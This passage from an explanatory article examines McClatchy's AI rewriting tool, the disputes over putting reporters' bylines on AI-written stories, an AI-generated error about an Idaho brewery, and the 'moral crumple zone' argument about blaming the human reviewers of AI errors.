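McClatchy's case for the tool is mostly about output. Eric Nelson, its vice president of local news, called it "a powerful addition to our toolbox", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. Nelson said the company needed more stories, and predicted that journalists who embraced the tool would win and those who were "defiant" would fall behind. A company negotiator, quoted by CJR, instead told the Bee's union that the tool would give journalists more time for original reporting.

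There is also a reasonable argument for naming the reporter. The facts in the new version come from the reporter's work, and leaving out their name denies them credit. The Herald's wording handles this fairly well because it credits the reporting without implying that the reporter wrote the text.

The unions object that an ordinary byline misleads readers and exposes the reporter to blame. Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles* points out that a reporter could be held responsible for a false or defamatory statement that AI wrote. Unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star have filed grievances over the tool, according to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* describes union demands, including a right for reporters to remove their bylines from stories that used AI without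 their consent.

An error at another McClatchy paper, the Idaho Statesman, shows how AI mistakes may affect people outside the newsroom. Clairvoyant, an Idaho brewery, announced in January that it would close, then in February that it would stay open. The Statesman reported both announcements correctly. But in June it published a list compiled by AI that described the brewery as closed, according to The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*.

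Mike Edmondson, a co-owner, said sales had since been down 20% to 50%, depending on the month, and that people still called to ask whether the brewery was open. Some customers may have stayed away because of the original, accurate report in January, so the list may not account for the whole loss. But the correct information was in the newspaper's archive, and a reporter who had covered the brewery would probably have noticed the mistake.

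A reporter whose name is taken off an AI version of their story may still have to check it. The reporters behind the Swalwell story had to check the AI version of their work. A reporter in that position may avoid public blame by withholding their byline, but the company can still hold them responsible for missing an error.

### Blaming the last person to check

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, developed the idea of the moral crumple zone to describe how people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

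One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but pilot error is only part of the explanation. The automation made those mistakes more likely by leaving the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returning control to them when something went wrong.

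In a newsroom, it is easy to identify who gave the last approval, but finding out why the tool made the error can take days or prove impossible. The reviewer may therefore get all the blame. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 2% of its summaries, and an editor who checks 120 a day catches 90% of those errors. Over 230 working days, the editor will still approve about 55 faulty summaries. An equally careful colleague who checks 30 a day will approve about 14. A manager who counted only the errors would think the first editor was four times as careless, because the count ignores the difference in workload.

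Stenbom Swedling warns that AI could put journalists in this position. The known cases offer only partial support:

| Case | Who decided to use AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| False quotations at Berlingske | The journalist | The paper suspended the journalist |
| False quotations at Ars Technica | The writer | The site dismissed the writer |
| False Poilievre quotation in The New York Times | The reporter | The correction said the reporter should have checked |
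| Errors in The Washington Post's podcasts | The company | The Post kept the product |
| Faulty sentence in the Sacramento Bee | The company | The paper deleted it without a correction |
| Unedited AI text at Politico | The company | An arbitrator ruled against the company |

The journalists who faced discipline or public criticism had used the tools themselves and could have compared the quotations with the originals. Elish's argument concerns people with much less control. No newsroom in these cases dismissed anyone for missing an error made by a tool that management had imposed. At Politico, the union even made the company answer for its decision.

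Six cases can't show how often reviewers take the blame, though. Newsrooms don't always announce discipline, and an editor can lose a promotion or a colleague's trust without any public record. The cases also suggest that individuals and news organizations are treated differently. Individuals lost work over false quotations, but the Post kept its podcast, and some of its journalists had pointed out this contrast.

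Punishing a journalist who is clearly at fault may still leave part of the cause in place. An automatic search for quotations could have caught the errors at both Ars Technica and Berlingske, but a newsroom that only dismisses or suspends someone may never add that check.

Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that a byline has always meant that the reporter answers for the story. Long before they had AI, reporters took responsibility for errors that came from a mistaken source or a bad transcript. They didn't need to control how the error arose, only to check before publishing. The Wall Street Journal's defence of Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-written column rests on a similar idea, that a person can adopt a text as their own without writing every word.

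This reply is convincing when a journalist chooses to use a tool and signs the result. Readers also benefit from having a named person to complain to, and automation bias seems to depend partly on how accountable people are. A reporter who knows an invented quotation could end their career has a strong reason to check the quotations.

The reply is much weaker when the newsroom adds the reporter's name. A reporter who signs a story has normally written it, or at least read it, and can ask an editor to hold it. Kaitlin Durbin was on her honeymoon when Cleveland.com put her byline on a story she hadn't seen, so readers couldn't tell from the byline who had checked it. McClatchy reporters who have no right to remove their names are in a similar position if they also can't stop the publication of a version they consider wrong.

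The Commission's definition of editorial control is a useful test because it requires the authority to approve, alter or reject a text. An editor who has that authority, the source material and enough time to check the text against it can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval. If the editor has 20 seconds per summary, much of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the pace. If the newsroom punishes every missed error the same way, reviewers have a reason to delete mistakes quietly, and the engineers won't learn that their tool is making them.
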